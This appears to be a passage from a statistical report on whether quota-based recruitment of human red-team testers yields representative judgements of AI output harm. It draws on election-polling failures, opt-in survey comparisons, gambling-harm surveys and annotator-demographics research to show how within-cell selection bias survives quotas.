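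The assumption is easier to satisfy when the weighting variables include a strong predictor of the outcome. Past vote strongly predicts the next vote, so a pollster who weights by it leaves less room for hidden differences between the sample and the population. A red team matched only on age, sex and ethnicity has no comparable predictor of how people perceive harm, so its organizers must assume that these characteristics are enough.

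Pollsters rely on two further assumptions, and both have counterparts in red teaming. The first is that they have correctly estimated who will vote, much as a company must know who uses its service and how often. The second is that people will vote as they said they would. In red teaming, testers' answers must match the judgements users would make while using the service (premise 5).

### Matching each characteristic but not the combinations

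Organisers often set separate quotas for sex and age, without controlling how many young women or older men they recruit. Setting a quota for every combination would be impractical. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and four levels of education make 240 combinations, so a team of 300 would average little more than one person in each.

The table shows an invented team that, like the users, is half women and half under 35, but has too many young women and older men. The table also gives two possible patterns of harm judgements.

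| Group | Share of users | Share of team | "Harmful", pattern A | "Harmful", pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 35 | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Women 35 and over | 25% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Men under 35 | 25% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Men 35 and over | 25% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Result for all users | | | 35% | 30% |
| Result for the team | | | 35% | 36% |

In pattern A, being a woman adds 20 percentage points and being young adds 10, regardless of the other characteristic, so the errors cancel and the team gets the right answer. In pattern B, young women object much more than everyone else, and the team overstates the total by six points. More generally, according to Sturgis and colleagues, weighting to separate totals works if the sample happens to have the right combinations of characteristics, or if the combinations have no effect of their own on the answers.

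This could matter for a joke about young mothers, which may offend young women far more than it offends young men or older women. An organiser who expects such a reaction should set quotas for age and gender combined.

### People with no chance of joining

Sturgis and colleagues also point out that in quota sampling some members of the population probably have no chance of selection. *Selection bias in web surveys* (2010) distinguishes this problem, under-coverage, from self-selection, in which people who could take part choose whether to. Quotas may hide both problems. For example, a quota for women aged 18 to 34 can be filled without including anyone who works nights, lives abroad or reads too little English for the task.

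Suppose a fifth of users could never have joined the team, and 25 per cent of the rest would judge an output harmful. A perfect sample of the rest would give 25 per cent. If half of the excluded users would judge the output harmful, the true share among all users is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 50 = 30 per cent. But the team's answers would be the same if none of the excluded users judged it harmful, which would make the true share 20 per cent, or if all of them did, which would make it 40 per cent.

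Weighting cannot directly correct for people missing from the red team, because they gave no answers to count more heavily. The organiser can only give extra weight to someone who seems similar, such as a day worker of the same age in place of a night worker. That is reasonable if working hours have little to do with harm judgements. It is much less reasonable when the missing person is a teenager, or comes from a country where a word that testers find harmless is an insult.

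### How a full quota can give the wrong answer

In a simpler invented example, everyone can join, the quotas match the users exactly, and in every cell 30 per cent of users would judge a certain output harmful. But these users are half as likely to join the red team as others in their cell, perhaps because the advertisement warns of offensive content and puts them off.

A demographic cell might contain 10,000 users, of whom 3,000 would call the output harmful and 7,000 would not. If one in 200 of the 3,000 volunteers and one in 100 of the 7,000 does, there will be 15 volunteers who would call it harmful and 70 who would not. The share of volunteers who say "harmful" is then 15 ÷ 85, or 17.6 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of the whole cell.

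The organiser fills the quota from these volunteers and does the same in every other cell. Each cell gives 17.6 per cent on average, so the whole team does too, however the organiser divides the places between cells or weights the cells afterwards. The team would match the users on every quota variable, but its result would understate perceived harm by more than 12 percentage points.

The error could also go the other way. If people who see harm were twice as likely to join, perhaps because they care about the problem, 46 per cent of the team would report it. Evidence on who does join comes later in the report.

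A general formula follows from the same steps. Let c be each person's chance of taking part, and let a be 1 if they would answer "harmful" and 0 if not. The expected number of participants in a cell is the number of users times the average of c. The expected number who answer "harmful" is the number of users times the average of c × a. Dividing the second by the first gives the rate among participants, and subtracting the true rate leaves

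bias = [average of (c × a) − (average of c) × (average of a)] ÷ average of c

The part in square brackets is the covariance between the chance of taking part and the judgement. It is negative if people who see harm are less likely to join, positive if they are more likely to, and zero if the two are unrelated. In the example, the average of c is 0.0085 and the average of c × a is 0.0015, so

bias = (0.0015 − 0.0085 × 0.3) ÷ 0.0085 = −0.124

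which takes 30 per cent down to 17.6. An advertisement that brought in ten times as many volunteers of both kinds would multiply the top and the bottom by ten and leave the bias as it was.

*Undercoverage and nonresponse in web surveys* gives the usual version of this formula, in which the covariance is the product of the correlation between c and a, the spread of c and the spread of a. There is no bias if everyone in a cell is equally likely to join or would give the same answer, because one of the spreads is then zero.

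### Why more testers don't help

With 300 testers, the team in the example would report about 17.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 13 to 22 per cent, well below the true figure of 30 per cent. With 3,000 testers the interval would be 16 to 19 per cent, and with 30,000 it would be 17 to 18. With 30 testers it would be 4 to 31 per cent, which just includes the true figure. The usual interval measures how much the result would vary if the organiser recruited again in the same way, so adding testers narrows the interval but does not move it towards the true figure.

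Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, sums this up as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". He also derived an identity for the error of any sample average:

error = correlation between taking part and the answer × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of the answers

The sampled fraction, f, is the number of participants divided by the size of the population. The correlation is calculated across the whole population, counting each person as 1 if they took part and 0 if they did not. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ. The identity is exact and requires no assumptions about how people entered the sample, but it does not account for errors in their answers.

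Suppose the service has a billion users and the team has 300 testers. Then f is 0.0000003, the square root is about 1,826, and the standard deviation of answers split 30 to 70 is 0.458. An error of −0.124 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about −0.00015.

The correlation in the example is large for this setting, although researchers in most fields would treat it as zero. A random draw from a billion people would typically produce a correlation of only about 0.00003, positive or negative. The example's correlation is nearly five times as strong, so the error is nearly five times the standard error of a random sample of 300.

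Meng also expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected error:

effective sample size ≈ f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ correlation²

In the example, the 300 testers estimate this one percentage about as accurately as 14 users drawn at random would. In Meng's illustration, a correlation of −0.005 makes an estimate from 2.3 million American voters about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

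A report may give a much larger figure that is also called the effective sample size. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, note that the usual effective sample size accounts for the precision lost through unequal weights but not for selection bias. Since the example's quotas match the users exactly, every tester has the same weight, and the usual formula would give 300.

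### Correlations from polls don't carry over

A correlation from a well-studied poll may not be a sound basis for estimating the error of a red team. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) reports such a correlation for a poll on the 2024 US presidential election. The poll matched members of an online panel to American adults on characteristics such as gender and race. Trump voters were still under-represented, with an average correlation of −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 among confirmed voters. The samples for individual states ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but their effective sizes were between 12 and 22.

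Putting the state polls' correlation of −0.0030 into the identity for 300 testers from a billion users gives an error of about −250 percentage points, which is impossible. Even if nobody who saw harm joined, the error would be at most 30 points in size, with a correlation of −0.00036. The possible range of the correlation depends on the fraction of the population sampled, and the state polls sampled between 0.02 and 0.06 per cent of voters, about a thousand times the red team's fraction.

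In the table, people who see harm are half as likely to join, as in the invented example, and only the numbers of users and testers change.

| Users | Testers | Sampled fraction | Correlation | Error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 | 0.0003 | −0.0047 | −12.4 points | 14 |
| 1 billion | 300 | 0.0000003 | −0.00015 | −12.4 points | 14 |
| 1 billion | 30,000 | 0.00003 | −0.0015 | −12.4 points | 14 |

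The correlation varies by a factor of about 30 while the error stays the same. Anyone applying evidence from one exercise to another should therefore compare how likely people who see harm are to join with how likely people who don't see it are. A statement such as "people who see harm are half as likely to volunteer" means the same for a team of any size.

Chooi could calculate the correlation only because the election had revealed the true vote. As Meng explains, it can't be calculated from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample took part. A red team in which 17.6 per cent of members report harm would look exactly the same if 17.6 per cent of users saw harm and everyone were equally likely to join. Pollsters can eventually check their sample against the election result, but red teams have no comparable record of how all users perceive harm.

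### When quotas are enough

The best defence of quotas is that they remove bias completely if the quota variables capture everything that links whether people take part to how they judge harm. Meng's *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* (2022) makes the general point that researchers can reduce the bias when known characteristics fully explain who takes part.

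In the earlier invented example, 60 per cent of users are younger and 40 per cent are older. Among younger users, 20 per cent judge an output harmful, compared with 40 per cent of older users, so the true figure for all users is 28 per cent. If younger people are twice as likely to answer an advertisement, an open call will produce three younger testers for every older one, and 25 per cent of testers will judge the output harmful. Quotas for age would bring this back to 28 per cent, provided that the volunteers in each age group are typical of that group.

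Quotas thus remove the error that comes from differences between cells, but not the error from differences within them. In the example with 30 per cent in every cell, all of the error came from differences within the cells, so the quotas did not reduce it.

Kawano and colleagues describe two ways to deal with the bias that remains after matching demographics. One is to learn what determines people's chances of taking part and give more weight to participants who were unlikely to join. The other is to predict people's answers from known characteristics so well that the prediction errors are unrelated to whether they take part. Either is enough if it succeeds. An organiser who suspects that experience of online abuse affects both volunteering and judgement could add a quota for it, but would first need to know how many users have had that experience, which censuses don't collect data on.

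Premise 2 doesn't have to hold perfectly either. If people who see harm are 20 per cent less likely to join, instead of 50 per cent, the team will report 25.5 per cent when the true share is 30. That error of 4.5 points is slightly smaller than the margin of error of a random sample of 300, which is about five points. A company can accept this error if it only needs to know whether the share is nearer 30 per cent or 3, but not if it wants to detect a change of two points.

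Defenders of quotas can also argue that real random samples fall short of the ideal. In a debate in The Survey Statistician (2026), Changbao Wu called probability sampling a "fairy tale" that often fails in practice, because lists of the population are incomplete and many people refuse to answer. The bias formula applies to refusals as well. If people who see harm are half as likely as others to reply to an invitation, a random draw of users will also produce an estimate of 17.6 per cent.

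Li-Chun Zhang disagreed, replying that refusals now affect both random and quota surveys, so the remaining difference is how people are initially selected. A random sample can also be used for any question, while researchers using a quota sample must argue separately for each question that their participants are typical in the relevant respect. A red team's views might be typical on medical advice but quite untypical on insults.

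With a random draw, the organiser also knows how many people did not answer. Suppose that 60 per cent of the selected users respond and 18 per cent of those say "harmful". The share among everyone selected then lies between 11 per cent, if no nonrespondents would have said "harmful", and 51 per cent, if all of them would have. The organiser can narrow this range by following up with nonrespondents. For a quota team of 300 from a billion users, the same calculation gives a range of almost 0 to 100 per cent. But the random draw's advantage depends on the response rate. If only 5 per cent of the selected users respond, the range runs from 1 to 96 per cent, and the random survey relies on premise 2 almost as heavily as the quota team does.

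## The record of quota polls and opt-in surveys

Election pollsters have used quotas since the 1930s, and they can check their estimates against the result of each election. No other field has tested premise 2, the assumption that people who take part resemble the others in their quota cell, so often or so publicly. Most quota polls have come within a few points of the result. Some have failed badly, and those failures are useful because researchers have studied their causes closely.

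### 1936: small quota polls against two million postcards

The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, had picked the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932 by posting ballot cards to the public and counting those returned. In 1936 it sent out about ten million cards, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registers, and got nearly 2.4 million back. It printed the totals "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted", in an article reproduced on the website History Matters. Alf Landon, the Republican, had 1,293,669 votes and President Franklin Roosevelt had 972,897. Roosevelt's share of the vote for the two main candidates was 42.9 per cent in the poll and 62.5 per cent in the election.

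George Gallup and Archibald Crossley questioned far fewer people than the *Digest*, chose them by quota, and expected Roosevelt to win easily. Time magazine reported that Gallup gave him 477 of the 531 electoral votes and Crossley 406, compared with the *Digest*'s 161. Roosevelt won 523, and the *Digest* went out of business two years later.

Gallup blamed the *Digest*'s mailing list, because people with telephones and cars were richer than most voters. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, checked this explanation against a May 1937 survey in which Gallup asked people whether they had received a *Digest* card, whether they had returned it and how they had voted. By Lusinchi's estimate, Roosevelt would have had 56.6 per cent if everyone on the list had replied. The list therefore accounts for 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error, and nonresponse for the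 other 13.7. About 31 per cent of Landon's supporters on the list returned the card, compared with 18 per cent of Roosevelt's.

These figures are rough. The 1937 survey was itself a quota poll, and 64 per cent of its respondents who had received a card said they had returned it, when the real figure was 24 per cent. Peverill Squire had earlier used the same survey to attribute 11 points of the error to the list and 7 to the replies. But both analyses found that Roosevelt would have come out ahead if everyone had answered.

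Lusinchi also broke the replies down by occupation, which shows what a quota for occupation could have done.

| Occupation | Roosevelt supporters who replied | Landon supporters who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 16% | 43% |
| Business | 19% | 35% |
| Skilled worker | 21% | 37% |
| Unskilled worker | 20% | 29% |
| Farm | 15% | 19% |

Each row is based on 77 to 173 people, and the differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Still, Landon's supporters replied at a higher rate in every row. If the *Digest* had filled quotas for occupation, it would have had the right number of professionals, but too many of them would still have disliked Roosevelt.

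According to Lusinchi, Gallup set quotas for party preference as well as for state, town or country, sex, age and income. Asking people their party preference comes close to asking how they will vote, so Gallup's success in 1936 is better evidence for quotas that include a strong predictor of the answer than for demographic quotas alone.

### 1948: the wrong winner

Twelve years later, Crossley, Gallup and Elmo Roper all expected President Harry Truman to lose to Thomas Dewey. According to Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*, they gave Truman 45, 44 and 38 per cent. He won 50 per cent and beat Dewey by about five points, so their polls missed the margin by 10, 11 and 20 points respectively.

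All three organisations used quotas. Each interviewer had to find set numbers of people by area, sex, age, race and economic status, but could choose anyone who fitted. A common explanation is that Republicans were slightly easier to find and interview, so interviewers chose too many of them in each category.

The pollsters also stopped too early. Gallup's last poll dates from mid-October, about two weeks before the vote, so it missed any later changes of mind. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer had no doubt that opinion had shifted substantially in those last two weeks. He thought Gallup and Crossley might have been almost right when they took their final polls, but he did not say the same of Roper.

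The US Social Science Research Council quickly set up a committee to investigate. The committee blamed more than the use of quotas. It found fault with the sampling and interviewing, and also with the forecasting, because the pollsters had missed late changes of mind and misjudged what undecided voters would do.

The committee had reasons to be gentle. In a later article, Lusinchi says it kept the dispute over quotas from becoming the main focus. Social scientists were then trying to get their subjects included in the planned National Science Foundation, and a public quarrel about their main research tool would not have helped their case. The committee also let the pollsters comment on its work. Its report is therefore weak evidence that the quotas did either much harm or little.

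Gallup's longer record adds a little evidence. The figures below come from The Christian Science Monitor's *The Gallup scorecard*, recalculated as the Democrat's share of the vote for the two main candidates.

| Election | Gallup's last poll | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 55.7% | 62.5% | −6.8 points |
| 1940 | 52.0% | 55.0% | −3.0 points |
| 1944 | 51.5% | 53.8% | −2.3 points |
| 1948 | 47.3% | 52.3% | −5.0 points |

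Gallup underestimated the Democrat four times in a row. Chance alone would produce four errors in the same direction one time in eight, so the run only hints at a lasting bias, and in 1952 Gallup overestimated the Democrat by more than four points. The error was larger in 1936 than in 1948, yet Lusinchi points out that contemporaries praised the 1936 poll for "astounding accuracy". Roosevelt's lead was so large that a seven-point error did not change the predicted winner, while Truman's was small enough for a five-point error to do so.

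The same would be true of a company that wants to know whether most of its users object to a reply. If 80 per cent do, almost any sample will give the right answer. Correct answers on easy cases are therefore weak evidence of how well the method will do on close ones.

### 2015: a British inquiry rules out the other explanations

Before the British general election of May 2015, the final polls by the nine members of the British Polling Council ranged from a two-point Labour lead to a one-point Conservative lead. The Conservatives won by 6.5 points. The polls were off by only about one point on average for the smaller parties, but by nearly seven points for the gap between the two large ones, which was the figure of most interest.

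The inquiry into the failure had much better evidence than the American committee of 1948, because the pollsters gave it their data on individual respondents. It first examined whether voters had changed their minds. Several companies had questioned the same people again after the election, and their answers moved towards the Conservatives by between 0.6 and 1.8 points on average, depending on how the inquiry combined the surveys. The second interviews also count against the idea that "shy Tories" had lied about their intentions, unless those voters lied again after the election.

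Misjudged turnout explained little of the polls' error. The pollsters' estimates of each person's chance of voting were poor, but when the inquiry kept only the people who later said they had voted, the estimated Conservative lead hardly changed. Ordinary sampling error did not explain the miss either. The inquiry calculated how much each company's result would vary if it recruited again in the same way, and none of the nine resulting intervals included the real lead.

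The remaining explanation was the samples. Interviewers for two academic surveys, the British Election Study and British Social Attitudes, visited randomly chosen addresses, went back repeatedly and accepted no substitutes. A little over half of the people selected took part. These surveys showed Conservative leads of seven and six points. Both took place after the election, when some people may have falsely remembered voting for the winner. But the pollsters' own samples were still wrong when questioned after the election, so the timing doesn't explain the difference.

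The inquiry also examined the polls' errors within the groups that pollsters had matched to the population, which is the most direct test of premise 2 in the record. The polls were about equally wrong for men and women. They underestimated the Conservative lead among people aged 45 to 64, among people who had voted Conservative in 2010 and in the regions where the party was strongest. The pollsters had the right number of people in these groups, but too few of them were Conservatives.

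In three online polls whose data included exact ages, the over-65s were too young, with many people in their late sixties and almost nobody over 90. This made little difference, because the Conservative lead was 22 points among voters aged 65 to 74 and 21 points among older voters. It may have mattered more that the polls contained too many people who said they had voted in 2010, especially among the youngest. This suggests that people who answer polls are more interested in politics than others their age. An organiser who checks a red team's demographics would notice a shortage of 80-year-olds, but not an unusual interest in AI among the testers.

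Weighting did not correct the samples, even though eight of the nine companies weighted by past vote or party attachment. It did make the results more stable. Most of the companies' estimates of each party's share would have varied less from poll to poll than estimates from simple random samples of the same size. A reader could easily have mistaken this consistency for accuracy.

### 2024: matching alone, and finished polls

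Chooi's analysis of the 2024 US presidential election, which showed that Trump voters were under-represented, isolates the effect of matching people on their characteristics. The data come from the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of 60,000 American adults. The study uses a more exact version of quota filling, in which its organisers draw a person from a large census survey, look for the most similar member of the polling company YouGov's online panel, and repeat this until the sample is full.

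Before weighting, the state estimates of Donald Trump's share were typically off by about 13 points and almost always too low, while those of Kamala Harris's share were typically off by about five points. The 4,222 people in Texas estimated Trump's share about as accurately as 19 voters drawn at random would have, and the 88 in Wyoming did about as well as 17 randomly drawn voters.

The effective sample sizes, between 12 and 22 in every state, look worse than a published poll's would because they were calculated from all respondents, including people who did not vote, and before the final weighting. Leaving out the non-voters helps only a little, since the typical error for Trump was still about 12 points among confirmed voters. The final weighting greatly reduces the error, but it uses the 2024 election result, so it can't show how accurate the survey would have been before the election.

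Finished polls did much better. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) reported in 2025 that the 2024 polls missed the margin between the candidates by an average of 3.3 points, which made it a good year for polling. This is consistent with Chooi because pollsters weight their samples before they publish, often by past vote, while Chooi's effective sample sizes show what matching achieved by itself. A red team that fills its quotas and reports the percentage is closer to the unweighted sample.

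Polls can be wrong about the winner of a close race even in a year when they are accurate overall. Chooi cites an average of 25 polls that had Harris ahead by 1.6 points, but Trump won the national vote by 1.5.

The AAPOR task force also found that polls disagreed widely about subgroups. Errors in different groups can cancel in the total, so a poll may be accurate for the country as a whole but wrong about young men or Hispanic women. This matters for red teams because organisers often recruit by group to report what each group thinks.

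### Surveys on other subjects

Elections are only one subject, and pollsters have had decades to practise predicting them. In 2023, Pew Research Center tested online surveys more broadly, comparing three opt-in samples with three probability panels, whose members were recruited at random. It checked both against 28 benchmarks, which were facts about American adults drawn from reliable sources such as large government surveys. The opt-in samples were wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. Everyone answered online, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how honestly they answered. The opt-in samples did worst on young adults and Hispanic adults, two groups for which an organiser might well set a quota.

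An average error of 5.8 points would be tolerable for many purposes, but an organiser can infer little from it about the error on a single question. Some errors were much larger than the average, and nobody could have identified them without the benchmark.

Errors can also create a false trend. In 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published "The Quiet Revival", a report on churchgoing in England and Wales based on opt-in surveys by YouGov. The share of people aged 18 to 24 who said they went to church at least monthly rose from 4 per cent in the 2018 survey to 16 per cent in the 2024 survey, which covered more than 13,000 adults. British Social Attitudes, which selects people at random, showed no such rise. In March 2026 YouGov withdrew the survey behind the report.

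A comparison over time works only if the error stays the same, but over six years the people on an opt-in panel and the care they take over their answers can both change. A company that runs a red team on each new model and reports that perceived harm has halved makes the same assumption. It would need to check that the testers had not changed along with the model.

### Gambling harm, a close parallel

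Among the subjects survey researchers have studied this way, harm from gambling may be the closest to harm from AI. Respondents judge their own experience, the subject is sensitive, and no official record shows the true figure. In *How survey mode affects estimates of the prevalence of gambling harm*, Sturgis and Kuha (2022) compared eight surveys that used the same nine questions at around the same time. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", and they counted everyone with a total of at least 1.

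In two national health surveys, which drew addresses at random and interviewed people at home, 3.9 and 4.1 per cent of adults in England scored at least 1. The online surveys gave figures from 7.4 to 16 per cent. The highest figure came from a sample of 6,944 people filled by quotas for age, gender, region and social grade. A health service that planned treatment from the online figures would expect two to four times as many people with some degree of harm.

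Quotas alone can't explain the gap, because three of the online surveys used panels whose members had been selected at random, and their figures were also high. But only 4 to 15 per cent of those selected had taken part, compared with about 55 per cent in the health surveys, so random selection had lost much of its advantage, as it does when few people respond to a random draw of users.

Sturgis and Kuha concluded that the online samples contained too many people who gambled online and gambled often. Between 15 and 26 per cent of gamblers in the online surveys gambled more than once a week, compared with 10 per cent in the 2018 health survey. The samples were similar in age, gender and ethnicity, though the online ones had more graduates. In one panel, people who rarely used the internet had dropped out over time, and the heavy internet users who stayed were much more likely to gamble online.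 An AI company that recruits testers online could have the same problem. People who spend all day online may have seen far more abuse than others of their age and sex, and may be more sensitive to it or more used to it.

Three years later, experiments showed that this explanation was incomplete. Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025), in *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*, invited 6,745 members of a randomly recruited panel to a survey. Half were told it was about "Health, wellbeing and recreation", and half that it was about "Betting, lotteries and games". Both groups then got the same gambling questions, except that a separate test compared two lists of gambling activities, which made little difference.

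The response rate was 41 per cent for both invitations, but people who received the one about betting were four percentage points more likely to report gambling in the past year. Sturgis and colleagues think the wording changed who took part, since an email seems unlikely to change how people answered later. The share scoring at least 1 on the harm questions was also 1.8 percentage points higher among them, but in an experiment of this size that difference could be due to chance.

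A few words in an invitation probably attracted a different set of people, but there was no sign of this in the response rate or the demographics of the two groups. This is direct experimental evidence for the problem with quotas. An advertisement for people to "find harmful AI outputs" is likely to filter people more strongly than a line in an email to regular survey takers.

Another part of the experiment compared answering online with answering an interviewer by telephone. The share scoring at least 1 was 4.4 percentage points higher online, a relative increase of almost half. In 2022 Sturgis and Kuha had thought it unlikely that embarrassment explained much of the gap, partly because people in a health survey gave similar answers whether or not a relative was present. The experiment shows that embarrassment probably does matter, although its effect may be smaller in the health surveys,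 where most people fill in the gambling questions themselves. So the low figures from the careful random surveys are probably underestimates, and some of the error that researchers had blamed on the online samples came from the interviews.

In a face-to-face survey in 2023–24, 4.4 per cent of adults scored at least 1, compared with 14.3 per cent in the Gambling Survey for Great Britain, whose respondents mostly answer online. Patrick Sturgis and colleagues estimate that the invitation and the interviewer together could account for five or six percentage points of the difference, which leaves four or five unexplained. Sturgis said in a statement published by the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, that no single study would determine the "true" values. After eight surveys and a set of randomised experiments, researchers know several reasons why the figures differ, but not which figure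 is right.

### Why quota polls usually come close

A defender of quotas could fairly reply that this is a list of famous failures. Thousands of quota polls have come close enough to be useful, and the 2015 inquiry itself called polling by some margin the most accurate way to estimate vote shares before an election. The defender could argue that if quotas work for elections most of the time, they should work for red teams too.

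The statistician W. Edwards Deming answered a version of this in 1947, in a passage that Lusinchi quotes. He wrote that even if a method has given good results for years, there is no objective basis for predicting how it will do next time unless someone can explain why it worked. The *Digest* poll had also been right five times in a row before it failed in 1936. People can explain why modern polls work, but most of the reasons are specific to elections.

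Past vote is one example. Most people vote for the same party as last time, and the number of votes each party received is public. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the electorate voted for party A last time and half for party B, and that nine in ten voters stay with their party. Both parties will again get 50 per cent. But A's current supporters are half as likely to answer a poll, so an unweighted poll puts A at 33.3 per cent. Suppose also that 55 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men support A.

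| Pollster matches the sample on | Party A's estimated share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3% | −16.7 points |
| Sex | 33.5% | −16.5 points |
| Past vote | 43.5% | −6.5 points |

Matching on sex removes almost none of the error, because men and women differ little in how they vote. Matching on past vote removes about three-fifths of it. The rest comes from differences within each past-vote group, because past A voters who have left the party are twice as likely to answer as those who have stayed.

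The *Digest* could have weighted its 1936 poll by past vote, because its cards also asked how people had voted in 1932. *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, by Chance, Kerr and Palmer, describes the calculation. Among respondents who said they had voted in 1932, 50.7 per cent claimed to have voted Republican, but the true figure was 39.65 per cent. Each of those Republicans should therefore count as 0.78 of a vote, and each former Democrat as about 1.2. The adjusted poll puts the candidates almost level nationally and gives Roosevelt 276 electoral votes, enough to win, but its estimate of his vote share is still off by more than 12 points. Past vote is a powerful correction, but the 1936 and 2015 polls show that it can leave a large error.

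After each election, pollsters also learn the size and direction of their errors and can change their methods before the next one. Chooi tried a simple version of this, using the bias in the 2016 Cooperative Election Study to correct the 2024 sample. The typical error for Trump fell from 13 points to five, without using the 2024 result. The correction worked because Trump's supporters were underrepresented to a similar degree in both years.

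### What could play the same part for harm judgements

A red team's equivalent of past vote would be a trait that strongly predicts whether a person will call an output harmful, and whose distribution among users is known. Organisers know the distribution of age and sex, at least roughly. They could ask testers how easily offensive language upsets them, which might predict their answers much better, but nobody has that information for all users. The 2015 inquiry advised pollsters to be cautious about weighting by characteristics whose population totals are uncertain.

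A company does have one record that covers all its users, which is whether each account has ever reported a reply as harmful. If it recruited testers from among its users, with their consent, it could check whether they had reported replies more often than everyone else. Suppose 3 per cent of users have ever made a report, but 15 per cent of the testers have. The company would know that its team was unusual in a way that probably matters, and could weight the testers' answers to correct for it. Reporting history would still be a much weaker basis for weighting than past vote is in election polls. Nearly all voters have a past vote, whereas 97 per cent of these users have never reported anything, and some of them have surely seen replies that upset them. An outside body that hires testers from an opt-in panel would have no such records.

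Polls can be checked against election results, but there is no comparable event in which all users judge the same output for harm. Complaints and cancelled subscriptions are a poor substitute, because people complain and cancel for many reasons and most who are hurt do neither. The nearest equivalent would be to show some of the red team's items to a random sample of users and work hard to get answers from those selected. Such a benchmark can have its own errors, as the gambling surveys show, but the company could use it to learn whether its testers were much harsher or milder than users in general, which it cannot do now.

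The company could then correct later red teams by the same amount, as Chooi did with the polls, but the errors may change from one red team to the next. The *Digest*'s 1928 poll overestimated the Republican vote in every state. Chance and colleagues show that subtracting each election's errors from the next poll would have improved the 1928 forecast, overcorrected in 1932, and still predicted a Landon win in 1936. The errors changed even though the magazine asked the same kind of question each time, about two parties that voters knew well. A red team faces new kinds of output with every model, so a correction based on how testers judged insults from the last model may not hold for emotional advice from the next.

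## How far demographics account for judgements of harm

Red team organisers have no equivalent of past vote and usually rely on characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, so premise 2 depends partly on how well these predict what people find harmful. Researchers have often found that demographic groups differ on average in what they find harmful, but people within each group can still disagree widely, and quotas do not control for that disagreement.

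### The gap between groups and the spread inside them

Suppose, with invented figures, that 35 per cent of a service's female users and 25 per cent of its male users would call a reply harmful. Despite this gap of ten percentage points, knowing a user's sex would be little help in guessing their answer, because most women and most men would not call the reply harmful.

Variance, the usual measure of spread, puts a number on this. For yes-or-no answers, the total variance is the share who say yes times the share who say no, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The variance between the groups is the squared distance of each group's rate from the overall rate, here 0.05² = 0.0025. So

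share of the variance that lies between the sexes = 0.0025 ÷ 0.21 = 1.2%

The other 98.8 per cent lies between people of the same sex.

This share is also a rough guide to how much of the error a quota removes when people's judgements affect whether they join. In the earlier example, where people who see harm are half as likely to join, the team reports that 17.6 per cent of people see harm instead of 30. With the rates above, a quota for sex would raise that only to 17.7. In the invented election poll, sex accounted for 1 per cent of the variance in votes and past vote for 64 per cent, and matching on each removed about the same share of the error.

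Unless the quota variables alone decide who joins, an organiser therefore needs to know how much of the variation in harm judgements they explain.

### From group averages to individual baselines

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, an influential early dataset on this question. For one part of it, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. Prolific, an online platform that supplies paid research participants, matched the raters to the US population by sex, age and race. In this report's terms, the result is close to a quota sample from an opt-in panel, though Pei and Jurgens call it a representative sample.

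Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White participants, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly. Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The statistical model used to compare groups accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not in how strict the raters were. Each person gave about 50 ratings, so a very strict rater adds about 50 high scores to their group's average, and the model treats these almost as if they came from 50 different people. A sample of 262 matched to the US population contains only a few dozen Black participants, so a handful of strict or lenient people can create or hide a gap between groups.

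Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the same ratings with a model that gives each rater a personal baseline. None of the demographic characteristics still had a clear effect by itself. The same was true in a second dataset, in which 1,385 people had rated social media comments for hate speech. The reanalysis shows that the evidence for POPQUORN's group differences was weaker than it had seemed, but it doesn't prove that the groups judge alike, because the method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero.

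Some combinations did still predict ratings. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the scores of older raters more than those of younger ones. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while the reverse was true among liberals. Quotas for age alone would miss this pattern, because the two effects can cancel out in each age group's average. An organiser would need to fill quotas for each combination of age and ideology.

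Another test is whether demographics help a model predict how a particular person will rate a comment. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) describes such a test with toxicity ratings. The researchers added components for each annotator's demographic groups to a model that learns from many annotators' ratings. The additions did not significantly improve its predictions. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average explains how its members behave.

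### How much country matters

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues found regional differences in ratings of offensiveness that remained after they allowed for age, gender or social status. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, who each rated about 40 social media comments in English. On a scale that starts at 0, participants from Arab countries averaged 1.19, compared with 0.80 for participants from China and nearby countries. Of the 28 possible pairs of world regions, 25 differed significantly.

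Country accounted for only 2.9 per cent of the variance in ratings, region for 0.7 per cent and differences between individuals for 39.5 per cent. Most of the rest presumably reflects the comments themselves and people's reactions to particular comments. Country and region thus make up 3.6 of the 43.1 percentage points due to lasting differences between raters, or about 8 per cent. If strict people everywhere were less likely to volunteer, quotas for country would remove only about 8 per cent of the resulting error.

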